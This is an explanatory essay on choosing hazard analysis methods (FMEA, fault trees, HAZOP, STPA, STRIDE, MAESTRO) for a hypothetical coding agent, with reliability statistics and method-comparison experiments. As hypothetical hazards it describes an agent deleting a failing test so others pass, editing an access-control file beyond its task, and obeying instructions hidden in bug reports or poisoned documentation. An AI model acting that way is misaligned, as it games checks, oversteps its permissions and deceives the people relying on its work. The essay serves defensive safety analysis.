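# Choosing safety analysis methods when the threats are newer than the evidence

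## The choice and the methods

A safety analysis method is a set procedure for finding how a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers have used such methods since the middle of the twentieth century, first on weapons and chemical plants, later on nuclear reactors, cars, hospital procedures and software, and recently on AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, files and websites. Someone who has to show that an agent is safe can choose a method with decades of use on older machines, or a recent one that was designed for agents but that hardly anyone has tested.

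A hypothetical company sells invoicing software. For some months its developers have used a coding agent that reads the code and proposes changes, and a person has copied in the good ones by hand. The company now plans to give the agent write access, so that it can edit files itself, run the tests and merge its changes into the official version that goes out to customers. The company has a few people and a few weeks, and it has to decide how to look for hazards before anyone switches this on.

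A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under bad conditions, though the harm may never happen. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review of methods for instrumentation and control (I&C) in nuclear plants, gives the example of a person who walks into the working area of a factory robot. This is a hazard even though nobody has been harmed yet. In the company's case, an agent holding a password that lets it delete the customer database is a hazard, and the deletion is the harm.

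A safety analysis produces a document that lists hazards and their possible causes, usually ranks them, and proposes design changes that would remove or contain the worst. The people doing the analysis find the hazards, and the method gives them a place to look first. That starting place depends on assumptions about how accidents happen.

### FMEA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) uses the simplest model of failure, in which a part fails and the effect spreads upward through the system until something that matters stops working. The analyst therefore lists each part, how it can fail, and what each failure would cause.

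IEEE's reference page *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* traces the method to the US military in the 1940s and to a written procedure of 1949. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, also dates the method to 1949 but found that authors disagree about both the year and the inventor. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, credit it to NASA in 1971. On any of these dates, the systems being analyzed were mechanical and electrical hardware.

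The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) sets out the steps, but excludes software. Analysts define the system and draw block diagrams of how its parts depend on each other. They check each part against a list of typical failures: it starts too early, fails to start on time, works on and off, fails to stop, loses its output, or gives a degraded output. They trace each failure's effect on the part itself, on the next level up and on the whole system, and give it a severity category, from I (death or the loss of the weapon system) down to IV (an unscheduled repair). They also note how an operator would detect the failure and what would correct it. They treat each failure as the only one in the system, but if nobody could detect it, they also consider what a second failure would do.

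Many later users rank failures by a risk priority number. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual form, in which the team scores each failure on three scales, generally of ten points, and multiplies:

risk priority number = severity × probability × detectability

The result runs from 1 to 1,000. A high detectability score goes, a little confusingly, to failures that are hard to detect.

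Suppose the company's list of parts includes the tool that runs the tests and reports the outcome to the agent. The tool could time out, run nothing, and report no errors. The agent would then merge the change, and customers would get invoices with wrong totals. The team might score this failure 7 for severity, 3 for probability and 9 for detectability, for a product of 189. A crash of the same tool might get only 3 × 6 × 1 = 18, because everybody would notice it. The silent failure goes near the top of the list, and the team can easily fix it by having the tool report how many tests it ran. Even a rough ranking gives the team an order of work, though critics dispute whether such scores can meaningfully be multiplied.

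### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis starts from one bad outcome and works back to the combinations of events that cause it. According to Boeing, Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived the technique in 1962, and Boeing then applied it to the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. The technique suits a missile because preventing one outcome, a launch that nobody ordered, matters more than listing the parts that could fail.

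The analyst writes the bad outcome at the top of a page as the "top event", asks what could directly bring it about, and joins the answers with logic gates. An AND gate means that all of the causes must occur together, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. The branches continue downward until they reach basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. Teikari illustrates this with a water tank that two pumps supply, either of which is enough alone. Each pump can fail in four ways. With "+" for OR and multiplication for AND, the top event is

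T = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄) × (B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + B₄)

Multiplying out gives sixteen pairs, such as A₁B₁. Each pair is a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. If the basic events are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 100, each pair has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the probability that at least one pair occurs is roughly 16 in 10,000.

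Teikari drops the probabilities when the system is software, arguing that software is either correct or incorrect and that engineers would fix a fault they knew about. This argument doesn't fit a coding agent well, because the same request can produce a good change one day and a bad one the next. The agent therefore has some kind of failure rate, but the company has no table to look it up in.

The logic is useful without any numbers. Let the top event be "a change that corrupts customer records reaches customers". The company plans to have a second copy of the same AI model review whatever the agent writes, so the top event needs a bad change AND a review that misses it. Write W for a slip peculiar to the writer, R for a slip peculiar to the reviewer, and M for a blind spot in the model that both copies share. Then

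T = (W + M) × (R + M) = M + WR

The algebra shows that M, a blind spot shared by the company's two safeguards, is enough by itself to defeat both. A different kind of reviewer, human or machine, would remove that shared event from the tree.

### HAZOP

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A great deal can go wrong in a chemical plant even when every component is working. For example, a valve may be open a little too far, or a tank may fill faster than it drains. HAZOP therefore treats accidents as the result of deviations from what the designers intended.

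A team from several disciplines divides the plant into sections, such as a length of pipe or a tank, and pairs each guide word from a short list with each property of the section. For example, "more" and "flow" give the deviation "increased flow". Other guide words include "no", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "part of" and "other than". The team asks what the consequences of each deviation would be. If they include a possible accident, the team also asks what could cause the deviation, which safeguards exist and whether they are good enough. Teikari estimates that this will probably take several weeks of meetings.

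Software has no flow or pressure, so analysts have adapted the word list. Teikari describes a version that uses whole phrases, such as "function executes when trigger conditions are not satisfied", and was applied to the software of a Korean system for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The project's engineers took the hazards from an FMEA of the whole system, ran a HAZOP over the software modules to locate the weak areas, and then drew fault trees for those areas to find the exact error in the logic.

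The company can do the same with the steps of the agent's work. For example, it could apply "as well as" to the step "the agent edits the files that the task concerns". The agent then edits the billing code and also the file that controls who may see which customer's invoices, because one of the tests fails otherwise. The cause is that the agent has access to every file. The safeguard is a reviewer, who will see a long list of changed files, and reviewers skim long lists. The team would probably recommend locking the file that controls who may see invoices.

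### STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) since 2004, mainly for systems in which software and people share control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) includes the Mars Polar Lander among its opening examples. The spacecraft had to cut its descent engines the moment it touched the ground, which sensors in its legs were meant to detect. The sensors were also expected to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software was not supposed to be running at that point, but its engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. It registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. An analyst who went down a list of parts and asked how each might break could easily have missed this, since none of them broke.

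STPA models a system as a control loop, in which a controller issues commands, something else carries them out, and feedback returns to the controller. In this model, accidents happen when the commands are wrong for the situation. A slide deck on the website of INCOSE, the systems engineers' society, compares the methods using two overlapping circles, one for scenarios in which something fails and one for scenarios that are unsafe. FMEA covers failures that endanger nobody, STPA covers unsafe scenarios in which nothing fails, and fault trees, HAZOP and STPA all apply where the circles overlap.

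Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lays out four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who or what commands what, and which feedback returns.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, unsafe to withhold it, unsafe to give it too early, too late or out of order, and unsafe to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
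4. Work out scenarios in which each unsafe command could come about.

Analysts often do the third step with a table of situations. Teikari reproduces one for the command "open the train door". Opening is hazardous whenever the train is moving. With the train at a standstill away from the platform it is hazardous too, unless there is an alarm, in which case passengers need to get out. A table for the agent's "merge" command might look like this:

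| Do the test results belong to the current code? | Is the change an urgent security fix? | Merging now | Not merging now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No hazard | No hazard |
| Yes | Yes | No hazard | Hazard |
| No | No | Hazard | No hazard |
| No | Yes | Hazard | Hazard |

Both choices in the last row are bad, so the company will want a third option, such as calling a human. The third row leads to a scenario much like the lander's. The agent runs the tests, and they pass. It then tidies one more line and merges. The test tool and the merge both worked, and the agent followed its instruction to merge once the tests had passed. But the design has no signal that the earlier test result no longer applies after the edit.

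Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, and many more. They developed the method, so the claim needs independent support.

### STRIDE and MAESTRO

Computer security has its own tradition, called threat modelling. In threat modelling, an accident is the work of an attacker who wants something and looks for a way in.

STRIDE is a checklist that Microsoft engineers drew up in the late 1990s for ordinary software. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (altering data or code), repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service (making the system unusable) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). Analysts sketch how data moves through the system and check each element of the sketch for all six threats. For the coding agent, they quickly find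 a problem when they check for elevation of privilege. The agent reads bug reports, which anyone on the internet can file with the company. An outsider can hide instructions for the agent in a report, and if the agent follows them, the outsider has in effect gained permission to change the product.

MAESTRO is the one method among the six that began with agents. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced it in February 2025 on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with the argument that STRIDE and its relatives leave out threats peculiar to AI. The name abbreviates "Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome". Huang divides an agent system into seven layers:

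1. the AI model
2. the data it draws on
3. the software framework that turns the model into an agent
4. the servers and other infrastructure
5. evaluation and monitoring
6. security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers
7. the surrounding ecosystem of users, other agents and outside services

Each layer comes with a ready-made list of threats. The analyst sorts the system's components into the layers, goes through the lists, looks for threats that cross from one layer to another, scores likelihood and impact, plans countermeasures, and monitors the system after launch. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, an undated elaboration, expands these six steps into ten phases. It adds, among other things, a phase for listing possible attackers (including hijacked agents) and one for reading the source code to check that the planned safeguards exist.

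The company would probably gain most from the cross-layer step. In one pattern from the ten-phase version, an attack spreads from poisoned data to an agent's action and then to the ecosystem. At the company, an attacker could alter a page in the internal documentation, which belongs to the second layer. The agent would consult the page while writing code and copy an unsafe setting from it. Other teams' agents would then reuse that code, including the unsafe setting.

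Most entries on Huang's lists involve an attacker. Huang gives less attention to agents that do damage without one. He does include goals that drift from the intended purpose, but his example of how they spread from agent to agent is poisoned data, which again involves an attacker. The ten-phase version goes somewhat further and lists hallucination and runaway agents. Huang illustrates the method with invented scenarios and reports no trial on a working system.

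AI developers also rely on model evaluations and safety cases, neither of which is a hazard analysis. A model evaluation tests what a model can or will do. The company might feed its agent two hundred bug reports with hidden instructions and count how often it obeys them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Both depend on somebody having looked for hazards first, because evaluators have to know what to test for and a safety case can address only the hazards that someone has identified.

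### Old and new

Whether any of the six methods counts as old or new depends on the field using it. FMEA reached the car industry in the late 1960s, according to SAE, the automotive standards body, and Shebl and colleagues date its use in healthcare from the early 1990s. Hospitals were then new to a method that was about forty years old.

The use of fault trees spread just as unevenly. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing more. NASA relied on FMEA and similar methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry turned to such calculations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the American regulator published its own manual, the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues,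 1981), two years later. In both industries, wider use followed a major accident, when the technique had already existed for nearly two decades or more.

STPA is somewhere in the middle of the scale. Ten years after the method began, Teikari found the experience with it very positive but still wished for more users and more independent reports. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 published hazard analyses of radiotherapy, of which 75 per cent used FMEA and 10 per cent used STPA. A hospital physicist can therefore look up how colleagues used STPA on much the same treatment machine. Software teams have less material to draw on, though the Eclipse Foundation's *RAFIA STPA glossary* now adapts the method's terms to software projects. For a team with a coding agent, STPA is about as unfamiliar as MAESTRO,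 but it has been used in other fields for some twenty years longer.

The company could run several methods, as the Korean engineers did, but each one takes weeks of skilled people's time, and somebody has to decide which to run first and which warnings to act on if the results differ. FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP have long been used on missiles, reactors and chemical plants, and STRIDE has been used on software that follows its written instructions. MAESTRO starts from the components that the company's system really has, but it has almost no history of use. To choose between the methods, the company needs to know what share of the agent's real hazards each would find. It doesn't have that figure for any of them, and it can't infer it from FMEA's decades of use on pumps or MAESTRO's close fit on paper.

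## What a track record can and cannot prove

Suppose engineers carried out a HAZOP before a chemical plant opened, and the plant has since run for thirty years without a serious accident. That record does not show what share of the plant's hazards the HAZOP found. To work that out, someone would have to compare the hazards the team found with all the hazards the plant really had. Few owners could make that comparison, because nobody hears about a hazard that the team missed and that never led to an accident.

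The plant's record is weak evidence about the HAZOP because so much else prevents accidents. Relief valves open when the pressure climbs, a spare pump takes over from a broken one, and inspectors order repairs. Some plants are also lucky. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous safety arguments, recommends weighing evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a plant has a 98 per cent chance of a decade without a serious accident if its HAZOP was thorough, and a 95 per cent chance if the HAZOP was useless, thanks to its valves and inspectors. A quiet decade then multiplies the odds that the HAZOP was thorough by 98/95, or about 1.03. Even if twenty plants had HAZOPs that were either all thorough or all useless, a quiet decade at every plant would not quite double the odds.

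Those percentages are invented, and nobody can replace them with real ones, because nobody builds the same plant twice, once with the analysis and once without. Comparing plants that had a HAZOP with plants that didn't would not isolate the effect of the HAZOP either, because an owner who pays for weeks of analysis probably pays for good maintenance too.

### The arithmetic of failure-free running

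Even as evidence about the system itself, a clean record is weaker than it looks. Suppose that each trial of a system fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so

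p ≈ 3/n

After n failure-free trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. The true probability may be far lower, but the trials alone don't show it. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula with 99 per cent confidence, which makes the bound about 4.6/n.

If the invoicing company tries its coding agent on 600 realistic changes and none does harm, the bound is 3/600, or 0.5 per cent. If the agent then merges 12,000 changes a year, the company can't rule out 60 harmful ones each year.

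Testers cannot realistically run an airliner long enough to show that it meets its safety target. Regulators commonly ask for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. To show this at 95 per cent confidence from running time alone, testers would need about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so testing one unit until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 units tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

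Testing would still take too long if testers fixed bugs as they appeared and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. They assumed that this steep trend would continue, but finding the last bug that had to be fixed would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

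The bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, illustrate this with a command and control system. After 6,380 units of running time, its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 74,364 units, nearly twelve times as long, the estimate was 1,054, less than four times as high. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

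Redundancy isn't enough to support the claim, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, much as two copies of one AI model can make the same mistakes. An engineer can multiply the programs' failure probabilities only after showing that they fail independently, and at these levels of reliability that would again take an impossible amount of testing.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can exercise in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so they don't qualify. The exception helps the invoicing company somewhat, because its agent might merge a few dozen changes a day and the company can run many copies at once. Three thousand harmless trials would lower the bound to 0.1 per cent.

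In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their paper after twenty years and write that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is now about the test set-up and the method for judging whether each result was right. The company would need realistic changes to test, and somebody who can tell harmful changes from harmless ones. Littlewood and Strigini also write that the limit on what can be claimed for software depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They reject the common reading that their work rules out any claim better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. A company that can undo a bad merge within minutes may need only a failure rate that it can feasibly demonstrate.

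The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are independent, and 600 changes to the same invoice template are not. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor who allows for correlation, and takes the most pessimistic view that fits the evidence, can eventually lose confidence as failure-free runs pile up. A very long clean run may mean that the system is good, or that the runs were much alike and the system is not quite good enough.

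Repairs raise a similar problem. Suppose the agent does harm on one trial and the company rewrites its instructions. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a finding by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assume the fix changed nothing, than to start counting afresh. With one failure in n trials, the 95 per cent bound is about 4.7/n. The company would then need about 950 trials in all, with no further failure, to reach the 0.5 per cent bound that 600 trials without a failure would have given it.

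### When the method's past successes are the evidence

If testing can't fully support a reliability claim, an assessor needs some confidence from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini show how much by considering an observer who initially knows nothing about the failure rate and updates using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After t hours without failure, the observer should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours. Someone who wants even odds on a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe before the test begins that the system can run that long.

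The usual source of such belief is the method: engineers built this product in a way that has always worked. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past use of a development method as a trial that either produced a good enough product or didn't. Starting again from ignorance, after n successes in n trials the probability that the next use succeeds is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Ten successes out of ten give an 11/12 chance that the next product will succeed. The same arithmetic applies to a hazard analysis method if a "success" means an analysis that missed nothing important. This calculation favors the method because it assumes that somebody confirmed each of the ten successes. Nobody can get that confirmation by testing for a product that must fail less than once in a billion hours.

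In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini found that advocates made very strong claims for particular methods of software development, usually without much evidence. By 2011 they saw disappointingly little progress. Standards prescribed stricter practices for more critical software, but there was still little hard evidence that these practices improved the chances of success. Nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property of a program later turned out to be false.

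The formula also assumes that the next project is drawn from the same pool as the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether, and how closely, building an automatic landing system resembles building a system that carries the pilot's commands to the wings electronically. They knew of no convincing way to measure this similarity.

### Carrying confidence over to a changed system

Industry has a phrase for relying on an old record, "proven in use". IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, admits such evidence only if the system is identical and people use it under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, have some sympathy with the complaint that this is too harsh. A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does, so the old evidence still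 has some bearing on the new case. The hard part is to say how much. (Doctors who apply a drug trial to a different kind of patient, and engineers who build a bridge longer than any that has been tested, face the same question.)

Their approach is conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete set of prior probabilities, which few assessors can honestly supply. In the conservative version, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the worst conclusion compatible with them.

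Littlewood, Salako and colleagues apply this to a system that engineers replace with a supposedly better one. Say that the old system fails on one demand in a thousand, and that the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, a system that is "no worse" is exactly as good as the old one, and a system that is worse fails every time. The expected probability of failure is then

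0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

If there is a 10 per cent chance that the comparison is wrong, the expected failure rate rises from the recorded one in a thousand to about one in ten.

A little testing of the new system greatly lowers the worst case. In a variant where the assessor also has a 1 per cent doubt about the old system's figure, the worst case starts at 0.111, then drops to 0.005 after ten failure-free tests and to 0.00104 after a thousand. Further testing cannot bring it below 0.001, because the assessor never stated any belief that the old system was better than that. An assessor who can defend a more detailed belief about the old system, such as some chance that it has no faults at all, can draw a stronger conclusion from the same tests.

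Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a shortcut that looks cautious. An assessor who is certain that the new system is at least as good as the old one might start with the old system's range of likely failure rates and update it with the new system's test results. The resulting estimate is too optimistic. Testing soon exposes a terrible system but takes a long time to expose a mediocre one. If the improvement turned what might have been a terrible system into a mediocre one, a test without failures would be less reassuring than the shortcut implies.

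Sometimes only the surroundings change, as when a company has driven its autonomous car in one city and wants to launch it in another. In an example from Salako and colleagues, the company wants 95 per cent confidence that the car causes no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. By the 3/n rule, this would take 300 million miles without a fatality. If the company can justify 90 per cent confidence that its engineers met a target 100 times stricter, 75.5 million such miles in the new city are enough, without counting any from the old one.

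More miles in the old city also help, up to a point. In some of the cases that Salako and colleagues calculated, the number of miles needed in the new city falls to zero. But as the record from the old city keeps growing, that number rises again without limit. The assessor has said that the new city is probably no harder than the old one, so the car could still be excellent in the old city and just short of adequate in the new one. The better the car does in the old city, the more weight that possibility gets.

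Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief absurd, but nothing the assessor has put on record excludes it. If there is a reason to expect success in one city to go with success in the other, the assessor has to state it and find evidence for it. Engineers made an unsupported assumption of this kind when they reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, the unit that tracks its motion, on Ariane 5. They wrongly believed that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it.

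Some changes give good reason to rely on the old system's record. If engineers add an independent safety monitor and change nothing else, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. The invoicing company is about to do the reverse, because giving the agent write access removes the developers who copied in its good changes. Any clean record from the past months depended on both the agent and those developers. The company can still use those months as evidence if the developers kept the proposals they rejected, because the harmful ones show how often the agent would have done damage alone.

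### Hazards that a method never looks for

A method's record raises the same problem when the hazards change. Imagine a method that finds 95 per cent of the hazards in older machines. Assume that this figure is sound, because decades of accidents and repairs have exposed nearly everything that the early analyses missed. A team now applies the method to an agent system with 200 hazards. Of these, 140 are of familiar kinds, such as a test tool that times out and reports no errors, and the method finds 133 of them. The other 60 are of a kind that it never looks for. An agent might, for example, delete a failing test so that the remaining tests pass. The method finds none of these, so its coverage, the share of the real hazards that it finds, is

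0.95 × 0.70 + 0 × 0.30 = 0.665

or 66.5 per cent. The team sees a list of 133 hazards, with nothing on it to suggest that another 67 exist.

The method's record can supply the 95 per cent but not the 30 per cent, because the engineers who built up that record had no agents to analyze. Yet coverage depends heavily on the 30 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the hazards were unfamiliar, coverage would be 85.5 per cent, and if half were, it would be 47.5 per cent. Perfecting the method on familiar hazards would raise the original figure only to 70 per cent.

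It may be too harsh to assume that the method finds no unfamiliar hazards. A HAZOP team working through "other than" could well think of the deleted test. If the method caught a fifth of the unfamiliar hazards, coverage would rise to 72.5 per cent, but that fifth is also a guess, and replacing the guesses requires studying agents.

### Confidence without evidence

A team that has spent three weeks on an analysis will usually feel safer afterwards, regardless of what the analysis was able to find. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for cases where a safety activity gives people assurance that the facts don't warrant. They identify historical instances, and they see it in everyday safety work as well as in hindsight, when accidents are investigated.

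The team at the invoicing company could easily list the parts of the agent system, fill in every row of an FMEA table, and end up with a document that looks complete. The table would have rows for the test tool and the server, but none for a stranger who hides instructions in a bug report. It would look just as complete if such an attack were easy, so its appearance is no evidence that the system is safe from one. One safeguard is to write down, before the analysis, a few hazards that would stop the launch, and to check whether the procedure could have revealed them.

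Most of the numbers in tables like this are somebody's judgement. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, ask when an expert's estimate of a safety risk deserves more weight than anyone else's. An expert might have information others lack, understand the mechanism that produces the outcome, or be good at forecasting in general. Private information and general forecasting skill help when past data are a guide to the future. Understanding the mechanism helps in new situations, if anyone does understand it. Expertise of every kind is weakest when there is little relevant history and the mechanism is poorly understood.

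Direct evidence on experts' accuracy is thin. Rae and Alexander cite Rowe and Wright's review of eight studies that compared experts' estimates with lay people's. The studies showed whether the estimates differed, but not which were more accurate. The experts also disagreed among themselves, which suggests that many of them were wrong. In another experiment, insurance underwriters did marginally better than lay people on some questions about mortality, which the underwriters dealt with at work and which has plentiful statistics. Rae and Alexander conclude that experts plausibly deserve special standing only on local mechanisms they understand well. They write in their abstract that combining several experts' judgements can help, but according to the paper's published highlights, combining estimates does not improve their validity.

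Research on Roger Cooke's "Classical Method" is more hopeful. The method asks experts questions whose answers the organizers already know. The experts answer with ranges, and the method gives more weight on the real question to those whose ranges contain the truth about as often as they should. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) used 49 studies to test whether differences between experts are just chance. They shuffled the experts' answers at random and found that chance could not account for the differences in the original panels. Some experts seem to be persistently better. Bolger and Rowe, two critics of the method, object that the test questions mainly reward skill at expressing probabilities, which may not carry over to the real question. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward this skill, and that there is no reason to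 think it fails to carry over.

The company's team put the probability of the test tool failing silently at 3 out of 10. This number could become a decent estimate, because the developers understand how the tool works and can check its logs to see how often it has returned nothing. They have no such logs for hidden instructions in bug reports. How often those succeed depends on what strangers will try and how the model responds to unfamiliar wording. The company could use Cooke's idea and ask each developer to predict how many of the agent's next fifty changes will fail the tests. It would soon learn who predicts those failures well, but it would still have to decide whether to trust the same people's estimates of an attack that nobody there has seen.

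## Experiments that compare methods and repeat analyses

Two groups can analyze the same design without anyone having to build the plant twice, and doing so takes little more than their time. If the groups use different methods, their lists of hazards may show which method finds more. If they use the same method, the lists show its repeatability, which is how closely the two groups' findings match. When repeatability is poor, the results depend heavily on who does the analysis.

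### Three methods in a classroom

In the autumn of 2014, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in an experiment at the University of Stuttgart. They divided 21 students at random into three groups of seven. The groups analyzed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Each group used each method once and analyzed each system once, so that a strong group or an easy system could not favor one method. For each task, the students had two hours of training in the method and then up to two hours for the analysis.

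The students wrote software safety requirements, which are rules the software has to obey, such as keeping the doors shut while the train is moving. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements on each list by the number that all the groups reported. They also sorted the requirements into types, such as missing input or wrong output, and worked out what share of the types each list covered.

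| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share of all reported requirements | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Mean share of requirement types | 0.400 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| Mean time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

These averages come from only three lists per method, but the published means, medians and standard deviations are enough to work out the individual results. The three STPA lists had shares of about 0.40, 0.45 and 0.47. The FMEA lists had 0.30, 0.32 and 0.36, and the fault tree lists had 0.18, 0.21 and 0.30. The lowest STPA share was above the highest share for either other method. A different group used STPA each time, so one talented group can't explain the result.

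The results for types are closer. The STPA groups covered 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 of the types, the FMEA groups 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the fault tree groups 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The best FMEA group did as well as the best STPA group. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their types partly from a book by Leveson, who invented STPA, so the list may favor the kinds of problem that STPA is designed to find.

The shares of requirements are hard to interpret because the three means add up to exactly 1. If Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had counted each requirement once, any requirement that two groups found would have raised both groups' shares, and the total would have exceeded 1. Either the groups never found the same requirement, which is unlikely for a train door, or the pooled count includes duplicates. If it does, three groups that each found the same ten requirements would each score 0.33. The score measures the length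 of a group's list relative to the other two, and a trivial requirement counts as much as a vital one. Readers can't tell from it whether the STPA groups found most of the requirements the systems needed or only a few.

The arithmetic also weakens the statistical test. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found significant differences between all three methods, but their test assumes that the scores are independent. When scores have to add up to 1, one group's long list lowers the scores of the other two groups.

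STPA's lead came partly from the extra time its groups spent. As a share of the total, the STPA list was on average 36 per cent larger than the FMEA list, but it was only about 10 per cent larger per minute of work. The FMEA groups stopped early, so they may have run out of ideas. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with more time.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that students may not represent professionals. Only five of the 21 had any background in safety analysis, and an engineer who has done FMEA for twenty years can draw on memories of past failures that students don't have. The result may apply better to the invoicing company, whose developers would also be new to whichever method they used. But the students had full design documents for systems with fixed rules, and no written design specifies how a coding agent will respond to every request.

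### Two methods and two analysts

Most of the early comparisons that favored STPA came from people who had helped to develop it. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) attempted a more independent comparison in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They compared the two methods on a car's collision avoidance system. A radar and a camera detect obstacles, a controller estimates the chance of a crash and warns the driver, and the car brakes by itself if the driver doesn't respond.

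Sulaman, a doctoral student, had already analyzed the system with STPA for an earlier paper. Beer, a consultant with about 25 years in software testing, did the FMEA from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. Neither had a time limit, and both took about the same time. Beer found 21 hazards and Sulaman found 22. They counted 13 as common to both lists, which makes 30 distinct hazards.

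This result does not fit well with Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find, and more. Their claim concerns causes, and Sulaman and colleagues did find that STPA gave more detailed causes for the shared hazards. But eight of the hazards on the FMEA list were missing from the STPA list. Two of these, failures in switching between automatic and manual braking, were among the three that Beer gave the highest risk priority number. A third missing hazard was an attacker who imitates one of the car's sensors. Sulaman's list also had several entries for unnecessary braking that Beer's lacked. STPA leads analysts to such hazards by having them ask about unsafe commands.

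Sulaman and colleagues also sorted the hazards by type. Both lists included many software errors, although advocates of STPA had written that traditional methods cannot identify them. Neither list contained a hazard from human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do in this system. The lists differed most clearly in hazards that arise from interactions between components. A few of these were only on the STPA list, and none were only on the FMEA list.

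Since each method had only one analyst, the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the person using it. Beer may have thought of the switching failures because FMEA took him through the brake system part by part, or because he had spent decades testing software. Having Sulaman do both analyses would not have solved this, because he would have remembered the first while doing the second. The solution is to have several people use each method, and Sulaman and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with teams of three or four.

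People's opinions of a method are easier to collect than evidence of what it finds, and the two can differ. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, Jung, Jedlitschka and colleagues (2013) asked 18 people from industry and universities to solve aviation safety tasks with ordinary fault trees and with component fault trees, which split a large tree into smaller ones that belong to parts of the design. Participants rated component fault trees significantly higher for consistency, clarity and ease of maintenance, but the number of correct solutions did not differ significantly. An experiment this small could easily have missed a modest improvement. Even so, a company that relied on the ratings alone would have been much more confident in the method than the results justified.

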